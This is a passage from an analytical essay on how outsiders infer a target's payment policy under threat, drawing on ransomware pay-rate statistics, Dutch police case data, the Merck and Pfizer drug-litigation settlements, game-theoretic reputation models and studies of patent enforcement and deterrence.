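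Verizon's figures suggest that the mix of cases is not the whole explanation. The share of victims that did not pay rose from 65% to 69% in a year, and refusals also became more common in cases that involved encryption. The increase is still weak evidence of a change in behaviour. With 400 cases, the 69% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, and the cases are not a random sample. The contributors, who include responders, police forces and insurers, change from year to year. After adding new contributors, Verizon had to restate the median ransoms it had published for 2023 and 2024.

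Victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, whose transfers are public, and Chainalysis works out which wallets belong to criminals. Blockchain tracing reveals payments that neither side reported, but it does not reveal refusals, so calculating a pay rate also requires a count of attacks. Chainalysis says the share of ransoms paid "potentially" fell to 28% in 2025, and connects this with a 50% rise in the number of victims that attackers claimed. If attackers invented a fifth of all the victims they claimed, removing those would raise the rate to 35%. Expanding the victim count to include payers that attackers never listed would lower it again.

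The totals change as investigators identify more wallets. Chainalysis first put payments for 2024 at $813 million and later raised the figure to $892 million. Its first figure for 2025 was $820 million, about 1% higher than its first figure for 2024. Chainalysis describes this as a fall of about 8% because it compares the first 2025 figure with the revised 2024 one. It expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million.

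Estimates of the typical ransom payment depend on whose payments a source includes. Chainalysis found that the median rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025, while the median in Verizon's data fell from $150,000 to $139,875 at about the same time.

Surveys can reach victims who told neither the police nor a responder, but some respondents may not know what their directors or lawyers agreed to. Proofpoint, for example, questioned 953 security professionals in 12 countries and reported pay rates as high as 93%, in the United States. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) covers only organizations with 100 to 5,000 employees, which leaves out the smallest victims.

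Proofpoint's figure also counts organizations that paid, whereas the other three count cases or payments. An organization attacked several times counts as a payer if it paid at least once. If victims pay 28% of demands and the outcomes are independent, 48% of organizations will have paid at least once after two attacks, and 63% after three. Repeated attacks could therefore explain much of the difference between Proofpoint and Chainalysis, depending on how often the surveyed organizations had been attacked.

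Survey results on stated policies are harder still to interpret. According to ITPro's *Companies are still paying ransoms to cyber criminals despite official advice*, the software company Cohesity found that 94% of UK companies had a policy of not paying and 97% paid anyway. If both percentages refer to the same companies, at least 91% of them had such a policy and broke it. But according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026), Proofpoint's pay rate for Britain was 58%. The 39-point gap between the two surveys suggests that they used different questions or reached very different companies. Both still suggest that an announced policy of refusing is a poor guide to what a company will do.

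Insurance claims data can leave out refusals, even though insurers have to document what they pay. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) examined almost 70,000 US claims but analyzed only the roughly 38,000 with a recorded loss above the deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder bears. That excludes the mildest cases, in which a target with a threshold rule is most likely to refuse. If firm A had a deductible of 1 and faced demands of 2, its refusals that cost less than 1 would be left out, and its apparent pay rate would rise from 40% to 44%.

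### Who paid in the Dutch police files

Police files record more about the circumstances of each case. In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) combined attacks that victims reported to the Dutch police between the start of 2019 and the start of 2023 with cases from an incident response firm. They removed duplicates, failed attempts and attacks on individuals. Victims paid in 119 of the remaining 481 attacks, all on organizations, or 24.7%.

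Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 40% of Dutch victims report attacks to the police. If the cases in their study were representative of that 40%, the pay rate among all Dutch victims could be between 10% and 70%, the same range as for the firm with ten attacks. The police files probably include too many large or regulated organizations, and too few victims that broke the law by paying a group under sanctions. They may also lack small firms that restored their data and told nobody, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear.

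TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* reports Chainalysis's pay rate for 2022 as 78.9%, which is above even the upper limit for the Dutch cases. Dutch victims may have been unusual, but the two sources also count victims differently. The gap between their rates is about as large as the whole decline Chainalysis reports from 2022 to 2025. A threatener or regulator who compared an old figure from one source with a new one from another could therefore infer a change in behaviour where there was none.

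Meurs and colleagues divide each case into six stages:

1. The attackers decide whether to negotiate or to demand a fixed sum.
2. The victim decides whether to negotiate.
3. The attackers decide whether to offer a discount.
4. They decide how large it will be.
5. The victim pays or refuses.
6. The two sides may have further dealings, such as a dispute over a faulty key.

For each of the first five stages, the researchers ran a regression, a statistical model that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. The table gives the results for three factors. It compares victims that could fully restore their backups with victims that had none.

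| Stage | Recoverable backups | Help from a response firm | Cyber insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers willing to negotiate | More likely | Not tested | Not tested |
| Victim negotiates | Less likely | More likely | No clear effect |
| Attackers offer a discount | Less likely | More likely | No clear effect |
| Size of the discount | No clear effect | No clear effect | Smaller |
| Victim pays | Less likely | No clear effect | No clear effect |

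Recoverable backups made victims much less likely to pay. By the model's estimate, a victim that would otherwise have had an even chance of paying had less than a 1% chance if it could restore its files. The estimate is imprecise, and the published statistics are compatible with a chance as high as about 18%. The total effect of backups may also be larger than the estimate, because backups discourage negotiation and the model holds constant whether the victim negotiated. Backups that worked only partly, or that the attackers had destroyed, made no clear difference to payment.

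The threshold rule predicts this, because working backups reduce L, the loss from refusing. The first-stage result is more surprising, since attackers were more willing to negotiate with victims that had backups of any kind, even useless ones. Meurs and colleagues suggest that organizations with backups tend to have larger systems or more valuable data, which make them worth an attacker's time.

They found no evidence that insurance made payment more likely. One explanation they offer is that a policy may cover business lost during an outage as well as the ransom, which makes both refusing and paying cheaper. Suppose an insurer covers half of either cost. A firm with no premium still pays whenever L is greater than d, because halving both costs doesn't change which is larger. Firm A would refuse more often. It would always refuse a demand of 2, because refusing would never cost it more than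 4 beyond the cost of paying, and its premium of 4 means it is willing to bear that much.

But the result is too imprecise to show that insurance has no effect. If an uninsured victim has an even chance of paying, the published coefficient and p-value imply that insurance could lower that chance to about 12% or raise it to about 92%. Insured victims also received smaller discounts, so insurance may affect how much victims pay even if it does not affect whether they pay.

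### Why higher demands seemed to work better

Victims were more likely to pay after a high initial demand followed by a discount than after a low fixed demand, which is the paradox in the paper's title. They were especially unlikely to pay fixed demands of less than €10,000. Read literally, this would mean that attackers could get more victims to pay by asking for more.

Meurs and colleagues attribute most of it to selection. Cheap, automated attacks reach many victims that have little to lose, and the attackers don't bother negotiating with them. Attackers make high demands of victims they think are worth the effort. Some of those victims can restore their files and never reply, so those still negotiating at the end are the most likely to need a deal.

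Their counts show how strong this filter is. Victims paid in 62 of the 87 negotiated cases (71%), leaving 57 payments in the other 394 (14%). Among the negotiated cases, the usual pattern returns, and victims paid less often when the initial demand was higher. They paid in 81% of cases with demands between €10,000 and €100,000, 75% between €100,000 and €1 million, 60% between €1 million and €10 million, and three of the seven above €10 million. Firm A showed the same kind of reversal when a threatener asked for more in its worse cases.

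Victims offered larger discounts did not pay more often either. Victims paid in 14 of the 16 negotiated cases with a discount of up to 25%, but in only 10 of the 17 with a discount above 75%. Attackers may offer the largest discounts to the victims who are most reluctant to pay. Meurs and colleagues also suggest that a discount from a high opening price feels like a good deal. This may have led some victims to pay, but the pay rate in negotiated cases fell as the initial demand rose, which is the opposite of what we would expect if high opening prices were themselves persuasive.

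To study the negotiations more closely, they collected 237 chat transcripts involving 23 ransomware groups from the public archive ransomware.live. By their count, 53 of those victims (22%) paid. None of the 43 victims who exchanged ten or fewer messages paid, compared with 45% of those who exchanged more than fifty. In the police data, however, negotiations that lasted more days were less likely to end in payment.

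The two results can both be right, because messages and days measure different things. A victim that has decided to pay still has to agree on a price, test the key and arrange the transfer, which adds messages, while a stalling victim can let days pass without writing. A long chat may therefore be a result of the decision to pay as well as a cause, and the transcripts do not show that exchanging more messages could persuade a victim to pay.

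### What the Dutch cases say about policies

The Dutch data partly fill the largest gap in a public record because they include information on what victims stood to lose by refusing to pay. With information on backups, a regulator could at least see that some refusals were easy.

The data do not show that any one victim follows a conditional policy. They compare different organizations, and only seventeen victims suffered a later attack. Victims with backups paid less often than victims without them, but each organization might have responded the same way whatever its losses. The organizations that would always pay might be the ones that neglect their backups.

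An organization's policy on paying ransoms may influence whether it keeps backups. A board determined never to pay has a strong reason to invest in backups, so organizations with low losses may also have high premiums. The effect of backups in the regression would then combine the two, and a regulator who attributed all of it to lower losses would underestimate how determined those boards were not to pay.

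To separate them, a researcher would need several cases from the same organization, with an estimate of the loss from refusing in each. If the organization paid demands of 2 when the loss would have been 7, 8 and 9 and refused when it would have been 3, 4 and 5, its threshold would be between 5 and 7 and its premium between 3 and 5. A researcher could learn more about the premium from these six cases than from any number of payments and refusals without the losses. Only one of the researchers had full access to the Dutch case files, so outsiders could not make this calculation even if the files contained such cases.

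### What reporting laws reveal, and to whom

Governments can require victims to disclose what other sources miss. Since 30 May 2025, Australian law has required some organisations to report a ransomware or extortion payment to the government within 72 hours of making it. The law covers businesses with an annual turnover of at least 3 million Australian dollars and operators of certain critical infrastructure, according to the Department of Home Affairs' contribution to Verizon's study. The department began by educating businesses about the law and has been moving towards firmer regulation since January 2026.

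The duty applies only when a victim pays, so the reports have the opposite bias to leak sites. If all 100 firms in the earlier example were subject to such a law and complied, the government would learn about all 40 payments but not how many firms had refused. Leak sites would reveal 42 of the refusers. The government would then know of 82 victims and might put the pay rate at 49%, because it would still be missing the 18 firms that refused and never appeared on a site.

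A duty to report every attack would close that gap. In 2025 the UK government proposed banning ransom payments by public bodies and having victims report ransomware attacks whether or not they intended to pay. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) calls for companies in critical sectors to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, under a rule that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has to write. With both kinds of report, the agency could calculate a pay rate for the companies the rule covers, if they comply.

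Whether a victim complies with a duty to report all incidents may depend on whether it paid. A victim that has paid a group under sanctions would be reporting its own offence. If 10 of the 40 payers in the example did not report and everyone else did, the apparent pay rate would be 33% instead of 40%.

Governments learn much more from these laws than threateners do. CIRCIA exempts individual reports from public records requests and has the agency publish anonymized findings. A threatener could learn from these findings how often hospitals pay, for example, but not how often a particular hospital does. The agency might be able to follow the same hospital through several cases, but it would also need to know the losses to judge the hospital's policy.

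### The Silent Ransom Group leak

Attackers also keep records, and a victim that pays for secrecy cannot control what happens to those records. The Silent Ransom Group, also known as Luna Moth, steals files and threatens to publish them, mostly without encrypting anything. In 2026 it targeted prominent law firms. Its members phoned employees, posing as technical support, and some walked into offices and persuaded staff to let them use a computer.

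Law firms have strong reasons to pay in such cases, because the files contain their clients' secrets. The average ransom in Coveware's data rose by 176% in the second quarter of 2026, to about $1.9 million, while the median fell to $150,000. Coveware attributes much of the rise in the average to this campaign. Victims who paid would be hard to find in most other sources, because they would not appear on a leak site if the group kept its promise, and without encryption there was no outage for outsiders to notice.

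Later in 2026, somebody leaked the group's internal chat logs. According to Coveware, the logs exposed several victims that had paid to keep their incidents secret. Coveware does not name the victims or say exactly how many there were, and it uses the case to argue against paying for silence.

A disclosure of this kind can change a record years after the event. Suppose the firm with ten known attacks, three known refusals and one known payment turned out to have paid in two previously unknown attacks. Its pay rate would then lie between 25% and 75%, so the true rate could exceed the earlier upper limit of 70%. If the firm had claimed to pay only when refusal would be ruinous, outsiders could not tell from the new payments whether it had kept to that policy unless the chats also revealed what was in the stolen files.

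## What settlements and trials tell later claimants

Lawsuits leave a fuller public record than ransom payments, because anyone can look up which cases reached court and how they ended. A claimant, unlike an extortionist, may also have a justified claim. But the defendant must still pay or refuse like any other target, and its loss from refusing, L, is the damages it expects a court to award plus its own legal costs.

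An outsider who hears of a settlement could conclude that the defendant was liable, that a trial would have cost too much, or that the defendant gives in easily. The table shows an invented firm for each reading. Each firm faces a claim for 100 (in thousands) and follows the threshold rule, so the most it would pay is L − k.

| Firm | Chance of losing | Legal costs | Premium k | Most it would pay |
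|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liable firm | 70% | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Firm with costly trials | 20% | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Soft firm | 20% | 20 | 0 | 40 |

All three firms would accept a demand of 35, and the settlements would look the same. Now suppose a customer with an unrelated complaint sues each firm for 100. The customer has a 20% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each firm 20, so L is 40 for all of them. The soft firm would again pay up to 40, while the other two would pay nothing.

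### Merck and Pfizer

Two drug companies facing similar claims seemed to follow opposite policies. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, after a study found that it doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke in patients who took it for more than 18 months. Merck vowed to take every case to trial, according to JURIST's *Merck to pay $4.85B to settle all pending Vioxx lawsuits* (2007). It lost the first trial in August 2005, when a Texas jury awarded $253 million, which state law reduced to about $26 million.

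By November 2007, juries had sided with Merck 12 times and with claimants five times, according to a company press release that Bexis (2007) reproduced on a blog about drug litigation. Insurance Journal (2007) counted 10 wins in 15 verdicts, probably because courts had set aside two of the 12. In October 2007, Merck was still saying that it would fight every case individually, but on 9 November it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the 26,600 suits against it. Some analysts had once expected the litigation to cost $50 billion.

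Some evidence supports each of the three readings. The study made it plausible that Merck was liable to some claimants. Trials were expensive, and Merck had set aside $1.9 billion for its defence. They were also slow. At a rate of 17 verdicts in 27 months, the courts would have needed more than 3,000 years to try every suit. And the Los Angeles Times' *Merck’s Vioxx tactic pays off* quoted a claimants' lawyer who pointed out that Merck had promised to try every case and was now settling.

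The timing suggests that Merck's policy was conditional. In *Merck’s $4.8 billion Vioxx settlement*, Parloff (2007) recalls that Mark Lanier, the claimants' lawyer in the first trial, said he would advise Merck to "hang tough" for two years. By then the time limits for filing most new suits would have run out, and Merck could settle everything without attracting opportunistic claims. Merck waited three years, by which time it calculated that the limits had expired in 42 states. The settlement covered only people who had already filed or whose time limit Merck had agreed to suspend.

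Under the threshold rule, Merck may have had a large premium while a payment could still attract new claims, and dropped it when that danger passed. Suppose each settlement of $100,000 attracts half a new claim on average, and the company settles each new claim for the same sum. The new claims attract others in turn, so the first settlement eventually costs $200,000. After the time limits expire, it costs only $100,000. A company that would lose $150,000 by going to trial should therefore refuse to settle before the limits expire and settle afterward. An observer who followed the company only before they expired would think it always refuses.

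Pfizer sold two similar painkillers, Bextra and Celebrex, and withdrew Bextra in April 2005. Pfizer reached its first reported settlements in May 2008, just before the first Bextra trial, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008). That October it announced an $894 million deal to end most of the litigation. The Associated Press noted that Merck was paying five times as much.

Pfizer's and Merck's settlements differed much less per claimant than in total. Pfizer's total included $745 million for personal injuries, according to KFF Health News' *Pfizer Finalizes $60M Settlement With States Over Off-Label Marketing of COX-2 Inhibitors*. With roughly 7,000 injury cases, that is about $106,000 each. Merck's comes to about $103,000 for each of the 47,000 groups of claimants in its suits, or $182,000 for each suit. These figures are too rough to show which company paid less per claimant, since the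 two may have counted claimants differently and not all of Merck's claimants qualified for payment.

The strength of the claims also differed. ABC News' *$894M deal ends most of Pfizer's lawsuits* quotes Pfizer's general counsel as saying that two judges had found no sufficiently reliable evidence of extra heart attacks and strokes at the most common dose. ABA Journal's *Order Raises Question* reports that about a third of the cases before one of the judges had ended after his ruling on Celebrex doses. So Pfizer had also fought, but over scientific evidence rather than before juries. It may have settled cheaply because many of the claims were weak.

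Later claimants could not rely on the reported terms. Reuters' *Pfizer reaches deal with some Celebrex users* gave Pfizer's early offers as about $200,000 for each Bextra client and $40,000 to $50,000 for each Celebrex client. The *Los Angeles Times* reported the larger amount for Celebrex clients and the smaller for Bextra clients, although both outlets were summarizing the same *Wall Street Journal* article.

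### A defendant's gamble in court

Lee and Liu (2008), in *Reputation in Repeated Settlement Bargaining*, ask how two companies in such similar positions could behave so differently. They published a revised version of their model as *Gambling Reputation* (2013). In the draft, one defendant meets an endless series of claimants. It is liable either to all of them or to none, and only the defendant knows which. Each case has up to three steps:

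1. The claimant demands a sum.
2. The defendant accepts or refuses.
3. If the defendant refuses, a court decides. Its verdict is right with a fixed probability above one half.

Later claimants see verdicts and the terms of any settlements, but not the demands the defendant refused. The defendant's reputation is the probability these claimants assign to the defendant not being liable.

In one of the draft's examples, with sums multiplied by 100, each claim is for 100 and courts are right 70% of the time. A trial costs the defendant 2 and the claimant 10. A liable defendant therefore expects to lose 72 at trial, and a blameless one expects to lose 32. The defendant weights each case three quarters as much as the one before. With these numbers, behaviour changes at reputations of 30% and 70%.

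| Reputation | Claimant's demand | Liable defendant | Blameless defendant | Later claimants learn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 60 | Sometimes refuses | Refuses | The response and any verdict |
| 30% to 70% | 60 | Refuses | Refuses | The verdict |
| Above 70% | 32 | Accepts | Accepts | Nothing |

The claimant's choice sets the upper threshold. If the defendant's reputation is p, a trial brings the claimant an average of 30p + 70(1 − p) − 10, or 60 − 40p. When p is above 70%, this is less than 32, the most that a blameless defendant would pay. The claimant therefore demands 32, and both kinds of defendant accept. Nobody learns anything more, so a liable defendant whose reputation has reached this level pays 32 per case from then on.

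At lower reputations the claimant demands 60, the average amount it would get, after costs, by taking a liable defendant to trial. A blameless defendant refuses, because a trial would cost it only 32. A liable defendant would save 12 by accepting, but accepting would reveal that it was liable, and every later claimant would demand 72.

When a liable defendant's reputation is between 30% and 70%, it is close enough to the upper threshold that the defendant always refuses to settle and goes to trial. A blameless defendant also refuses, so later claimants learn which kind they face only from the verdict, which is evidence but not proof. From a reputation of 40%, one win raises it to 61% and a second to 78%, while a loss in the first trial lowers it to 22%.

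When its reputation is below 30%, a liable defendant would need so many lucky verdicts that it sometimes accepts. At a reputation of 10%, it refuses only about 26% of the time. A blameless defendant always refuses, so a refusal raises the reputation from 10% to 30% before the trial begins. A win then raises it to 50%, and a loss lowers it to about 15.5%. So any defendant that starts below 15.5% improves its reputation by refusing, even if it then loses in court.

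In this lowest range, the size of a settlement does not depend on how strong the case looks. Claimants demand 60 whether the defendant's reputation is 10% or 20%, but the defendant settles 67% of the time at 10% and 33% of the time at 20%. Lee and Liu connect this with legal scholar Janet Cooper Alexander's 1991 study of shareholder suits over computer companies' stock offerings. With few exceptions, strong and weak cases alike settled for about a quarter of the potential damages. A later claimant who knew only the settlement amount would have learned little about the merits of the case.

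### When gambling pays

A more patient defendant starts to gamble at a lower reputation. In the limit of extreme patience, it goes to trial at any reputation below the upper threshold, which does not change. But it may never reach that threshold. In the example, a liable defendant that starts at a reputation of 40% needs two more wins than losses to reach it. It wins only 30% of its trials, so its chance of ever doing so is (0.3/0.7)², or about 18%. If it starts at 5%, it needs five more wins than losses, and its chance is 1.4%.

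This is much less encouraging than the standard result, in which even a small initial doubt gives a patient player nearly the full benefit of a reputation. The results differ because each trial produces evidence the defendant does not control. To check this, Lee and Liu tried a variant in which trials are uninformative and the defendant may be a type that refuses to pay more than a certain sum. Reputation then became as valuable as in the standard models.

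More accurate courts can lead to more trials, and so catch more liable defendants. If courts in the example are right 97% of the time, the range in which both kinds of defendant refuse grows from 30–70% to about 17–87%. A liable defendant now wins only 3% of its trials, but claimants trust the verdicts so much that one mistaken win raises its reputation from 40% to 96%, and they then demand only 5. A loss does not prove it liable, because a blameless defendant could also have lost, and it can still accept the next claimant's demand of 87.

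Raising claimants' legal costs, which legislators sometimes do to discourage frivolous suits, can help a liable defendant. If a trial costs the claimant 17 instead of 10, claimants are more willing to accept a small settlement, so the upper threshold falls from 70% to 52.5% and the defendant needs less luck to reach it.

The reputation in this model is for being blameless or, as Lee and Liu put it in the later version, for having a strong outside option rather than for being insistent. In terms of the threshold rule, claimants are learning about L. A liable defendant that refuses a demand of 60 when a trial would cost it 72 behaves as if it had a premium of at least 12, but it hopes claimants will believe that its losses are small. A ransomware victim without backups does the same when it refuses to pay so that future attackers will think it has them.

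Lee and Liu suggest that Merck's record fits their model. Its first losses would have damaged its reputation, and later wins would have raised it until claimants settled for little. Expiring time limits explain the same settlement without any change in reputation, but they are not in the model, which assumes an endless supply of claimants. Lanier's forecast supports the time-limit explanation, since he made it during the first trial, before Merck had won anything. Both explanations may be partly right, because the wins could have reduced the settlement amount even if the time limits determined when it was reached.

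### Which disputes reach trial

Court records, like leak sites, leave out most of those who pay. In *Copyright Enforcement*, Luo and Mortimer (2016) studied an agency that licenses photographs and demands money from firms that use them without permission. The agency was sending about 1,000 demands a month in the United States but filed only 12 suits there between 2008 and 2013. They estimate that about one dispute in 5,000 reached a court. They also cite a 1983 estimate that 90% of civil disputes settle before anyone files a suit.

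The few disputes that go to trial are disproportionately close cases. George Priest and Benjamin Klein gave the classic explanation in 1984. Both sides estimate how a court would decide, and they settle unless the claimant is more optimistic than the defendant by enough to outweigh the cost of a trial. If a claim is for 100 and a trial would cost the two sides 30 in total, they go to court only if the claimant puts its chance of winning more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant puts it. Such a gap is unlikely when the evidence is one-sided, because small errors of judgement hardly affect either estimate. It is more likely in close cases, where each side can honestly expect to win.

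Suppose an industry has 1,000 disputes, with 700 strong claims, 200 close ones and 100 weak ones. If every dispute went to trial, claimants would win 95% of the strong claims, half of the close ones and 5% of the weak ones, or 77% overall. But only 1% of the strong and weak claims go to trial, along with 20% of the close ones. Of the resulting 48 trials, 40 are close, and claimants win about 56% of the 48. In another industry with the same win and trial rates but 100 strong claims, 200 close ones and 700 weak ones, claimants would win 23% of all disputes but about 44% of the trials. Someone who saw only the trials would therefore think the two industries were much more alike than they are.

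In Priest and Klein's theory, plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches one half as the two sides estimate the strength of the case more accurately, provided that both have the same amount at stake. Theodore Eisenberg reported in 1990 that win rates differed too much between types of case for one half to describe them all, but Joel Waldfogel found support for a tendency toward one half in federal court data in 1995. Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that any win rate is possible if one side knows more than the other about the strength of the case.

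Merck won 12 of its 17 verdicts, or 71%. A sample that small is compatible with a true win rate from about 44% to 90%. It also leaves out about 20 cases that were close to trial when judges dismissed them or claimants withdrew them from the trial calendar. If Merck had won all of those at trial, its rate would have been 32 out of 37, or 86%. Merck's promise to try every case did not make the tried cases representative, because claimants could still drop the cases they expected to lose.

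The photograph agency's records avoid this problem because they include every demand. Some of the demands also varied for reasons unrelated to the target. Late in 2013, the agency dropped a $400 charge per image from some of its demands and left the rest of the letter unchanged. A typical demand for a single image had been between $780 and $1,225. The reduction raised the share of firms that settled within 30 days only from 12% to 15%. The agency's average revenue per case fell slightly, but that drop could be due to chance.

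In a second experiment, the agency charged everyone the lower price. Some letters also mentioned that it had waived $400 and acknowledged that the firm might have used the image unintentionally. These additions raised the settlement rate by 12 percentage points. A deadline, after which the agency would reinstate the $400, raised it by another six points.

Luo and Mortimer think the unexplained price cut had so little effect because a smaller demand made the agency seem less likely to take further action. If so, the demand affected what firms expected to lose by refusing, which makes it harder to infer a target's rule by comparing its responses to different demands. The threshold rule treats the expected loss L and the demand d as separate, and an observer who assumed this would conclude that these firms hardly cared about the price.

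### Secret settlements and precedents

Lee and Liu's model assumes that everyone can see what a defendant paid, but in many real cases the two sides agree to keep the terms secret. In a model by Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum, as Lee and Liu describe it, a defendant and its first claimant choose between an open and a confidential settlement. A second claimant is less likely to appear after a confidential settlement, and the first claimant can gain from the secrecy.

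Suppose a second claim would cost the defendant 70, and that one follows an open settlement 60% of the time and a confidential settlement 20% of the time. Secrecy then saves the defendant 28 on average, and the first claimant can demand part of that in exchange for confidentiality. A large confidential payment may therefore reflect what the defendant hopes to save on other claims as well as the strength of this one.

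The benefit of confidentiality depends on its keeping later claimants away. Lee and Liu argue that claimants who would come anyway, and who know that a confidential settlement took place, would take it as a sign of liability, because a blameless defendant has nothing to hide. Confidentiality would then gain the defendant nothing. Patients harmed in a hospital know about the harm whether or not the hospital settled with someone else, but a buyer who has not connected an injury with a product might never sue without hearing of an earlier payment.

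Trials can also directly affect a later claimant's chance of winning. In a model by Yeon-Koo Che and Jong Goo Yi, a second claimant's chance depends on how the first case ended. Lee and Liu contrast this with their own model, in which a verdict affects what claimants believe but does not influence later courts.

This gives a defendant another reason to refuse. Suppose it expects 20 more claims for 100 each, and claimants have an even chance of winning.,Losing the present case would raise their chance to 55%, and winning it would lower their chance to 45%. The defendant then has 300 at stake, 100 in the present case and 200 in the later ones, while the claimant has only 100. The defendant therefore has reason to spend more on the trial than the claimant does, and to avoid trial by settling any case it is likely to lose.

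If a defendant chooses which cases go to trial, a run of wins would partly reflect that choice. Later claimants could take its refusals to settle as toughness, even if it was only protecting itself from a bad precedent and would be willing to settle a claim that had no bearing on others.

### Toughness in patent disputes

Patent owners' lawsuits provide some evidence that outsiders respond to a reputation for fighting. Like the chain store, a patent owner can tolerate a rival that uses its technology or fight it, in this case by going to court. Suing is costly enough to be a credible sign of toughness. Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis (2009), in *Reputations for Toughness in Patent Enforcement*, cite estimates of about $20,000 to obtain an American patent and $3 million to $5 million to litigate a dispute of average complexity. They also recount a report that the head of Intel once ordered his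 general counsel to file two intellectual property suits every quarter, to discourage engineers from leaving with the company's technology.

Agarwal and colleagues studied the American semiconductor industry from 1973 to 2003. They compiled firms' histories of patent litigation by hand and combined them with data on inventors who changed employers. To measure how much knowledge went with an inventor, they counted how often the new employer's patents cited those of the old one. Such citations normally increase after a move. The increase was significantly smaller when the old employer had a record of suing over its patents, and the effect was strongest when the new employer was young, small or privately owned. The effect was about as large for companies based in California as elsewhere, although they had expected it to be weaker there because engineers share knowledge more freely.

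A follow-up study, *More stars stay, but the brightest ones still leave* (Ganco, Ziedonis and Agarwal, 2015), found that inventors at litigious firms were also less likely to move to other firms in the industry. As the title indicates, a firm's litigiousness did not deter the most talented from leaving.

These studies are better evidence than the comparison of Merck and Pfizer, because they cover many firms over three decades. But they are not experiments, and firms that sue often may differ in other ways, such as having technology that is harder to copy. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because a company that fears a lawsuit might use a rival's ideas without citing them.

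Outsiders also can't learn much about a firm's rule from its lawsuits, which show when it fought but not when it let an infringement pass. If one owner sued over all ten infringements it found and another found a hundred and sued over the ten most damaging, both would have filed ten suits, though the first had something close to an always-fight policy and the second a conditional one. Rivals who counted only lawsuits might be equally wary of both, which would benefit the second firm.

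### How the public reads a settlement

Bregant, Robbennolt and Winship (2022), in *Perceptions of Settlement*, asked people what they infer when a case settles. In their first study, 265 Americans recruited online each read a short news story about one of five settlements, such as a fatal road accident or a complaint about police violence. Asked why the defendant had settled, 29% wrote that the defendant was responsible. Fear of losing, a wish for a lighter penalty and concern about publicity were each mentioned by 27%, and the cost or difficulty of a trial by 14%. Some people gave several reasons. Participants also rated six suggested reasons, and found it least convincing that someone had pressured the defendant into settling.

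Every story in the survey described a settlement, so the survey could not show whether the settlements had changed anyone's mind. The second study compared settlements with other outcomes. Its 391 participants read about a pedestrian injured by a truck, then rated the defendant's responsibility from 1 to 7.

| What participants believed had happened | Average rating of responsibility |
|---|---|
| The injured person had filed a suit | 4.59 |
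| The two sides had settled | 4.31 |
| A jury had found the defendant liable | 4.53 |
| A jury had found the defendant not liable | 3.78 |

The differences among the first three ratings could be due to chance, so on these figures a settlement was no stronger evidence of liability than the accusation. Adding a denial of responsibility to the settlement made very little difference. Only a win at trial clearly improved the defendant's standing.

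That result is less secure than the table suggests. Only 61% of participants correctly identified how their case had ended, so Bregant and colleagues grouped participants by what they believed they had read. When the researchers grouped participants by the story they had actually received, settling defendants and those found liable did differ.

The claimants in Lee and Liu's model draw a much stronger conclusion from a settlement than the participants did, because only a liable defendant accepts a large demand. But accepting a small demand reveals nothing in the model, and the participants did not know the amount. One person in the first study wrote that without the amount, the settlement provided "almost zero information". If later claimants think the same way, a defendant may limit the damage by hiding the amount, even without hiding the settlement itself.

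The participants were also judging blame rather than predicting whether a defendant would pay again. They thought a company was more likely than an individual to have settled because of publicity, insurance or a lawyer's advice. A claimants' lawyer might see any of these reasons as encouragement to sue the company, regardless of who was at fault for the accident.

### Whether settling attracts further suits

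The direct evidence that a settlement brings in new claims is thin, and comes mostly from people who work on such cases. Lanier assumed that settling has this effect when he advised Merck. Two law professors interviewed by the *Los Angeles Times* agreed with him in part. Stephan Landsman of DePaul University said that fighting early cases deters people with marginal claims from filing, and Benjamin Zipursky of Fordham University said that the time limits let Merck make an offer without triggering new suits. None of these informed opinions comes with a count of how many people sue after a settlement and how many would have sued without one.

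Merck's settlement cannot provide that count, because Merck waited until few people could still sue and then excluded anyone who had not already come forward. Comparing companies that settle early with companies that fight would not be enough either. A company may settle early because it expects many claims, and more suits would then follow its settlements even if the settlements attracted none of them. A convincing study would need something that led some defendants to settle for reasons unrelated to the claims they expected, such as the random assignment of cases to judges who press harder for a settlement. It would also need to count claims paid before anyone filed suit, which court records leave out.

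## Whether threateners act on a target's past

Merck's strategy relied on the assumption that people deciding whether to sue look at how a company treated earlier claimants. Every deterrence premium depends on the same assumption, because a target that accepts an extra loss gains nothing unless later threateners notice and stay away. The assumption is hard to test because there is no record of threats that were never made.

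### What deterrence removes from the record

Suppose threateners know that a firm's premium is either 6 or 4 and think the two equally likely. They always demand 2, and an attack costs them 0.5, so they keep attacking until they are 75% sure that the premium is 6. Four refusals in a row are enough to convince them. If the premium really is 6, they sooner or later learn this from their own attacks and stop.

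If the premium is 4, the firm refuses 60% of demands and has a 13% chance of starting with four refusals. Including longer lucky runs, its chance of ever convincing threateners that its premium is 6 is between 25% and 33%. (The odds in favour of 6 start at 1 and, when the premium is 4, stay the same on average. Attacks stop when the odds pass 3, at a value between 3 and 4, so the chance of this is between one in four and one in three.) Once the attacks stop, threateners can't see the firm give in, so its undeserved reputation lasts until somebody attacks for another reason.

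This firm's four refusals stopped the attacks for years, even though it would have paid 40% of later demands. A researcher who looked at its record might cite it as proof that toughness works, and in a sense it is. But other firms have much the same record because they have good security or because no criminal has heard of them.

### Challengers who come anyway

Political scientists ran into this problem when they tried to count how often military threats work. They distinguish general deterrence, which keeps a state from making a challenge, from immediate deterrence, which persuades a state to back down after it has made one. Only cases of immediate deterrence involve a crisis that historians can study.

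In the late 1980s, two pairs of researchers disagreed about how often deterrence succeeds. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett found that threats to defend another country had succeeded in 34 of 58 crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same cases and accepted only ten as real tests of deterrence, with at most two successes. They excluded most of the others because they saw too little evidence that the challenger meant to attack or that the defender meant to fight.

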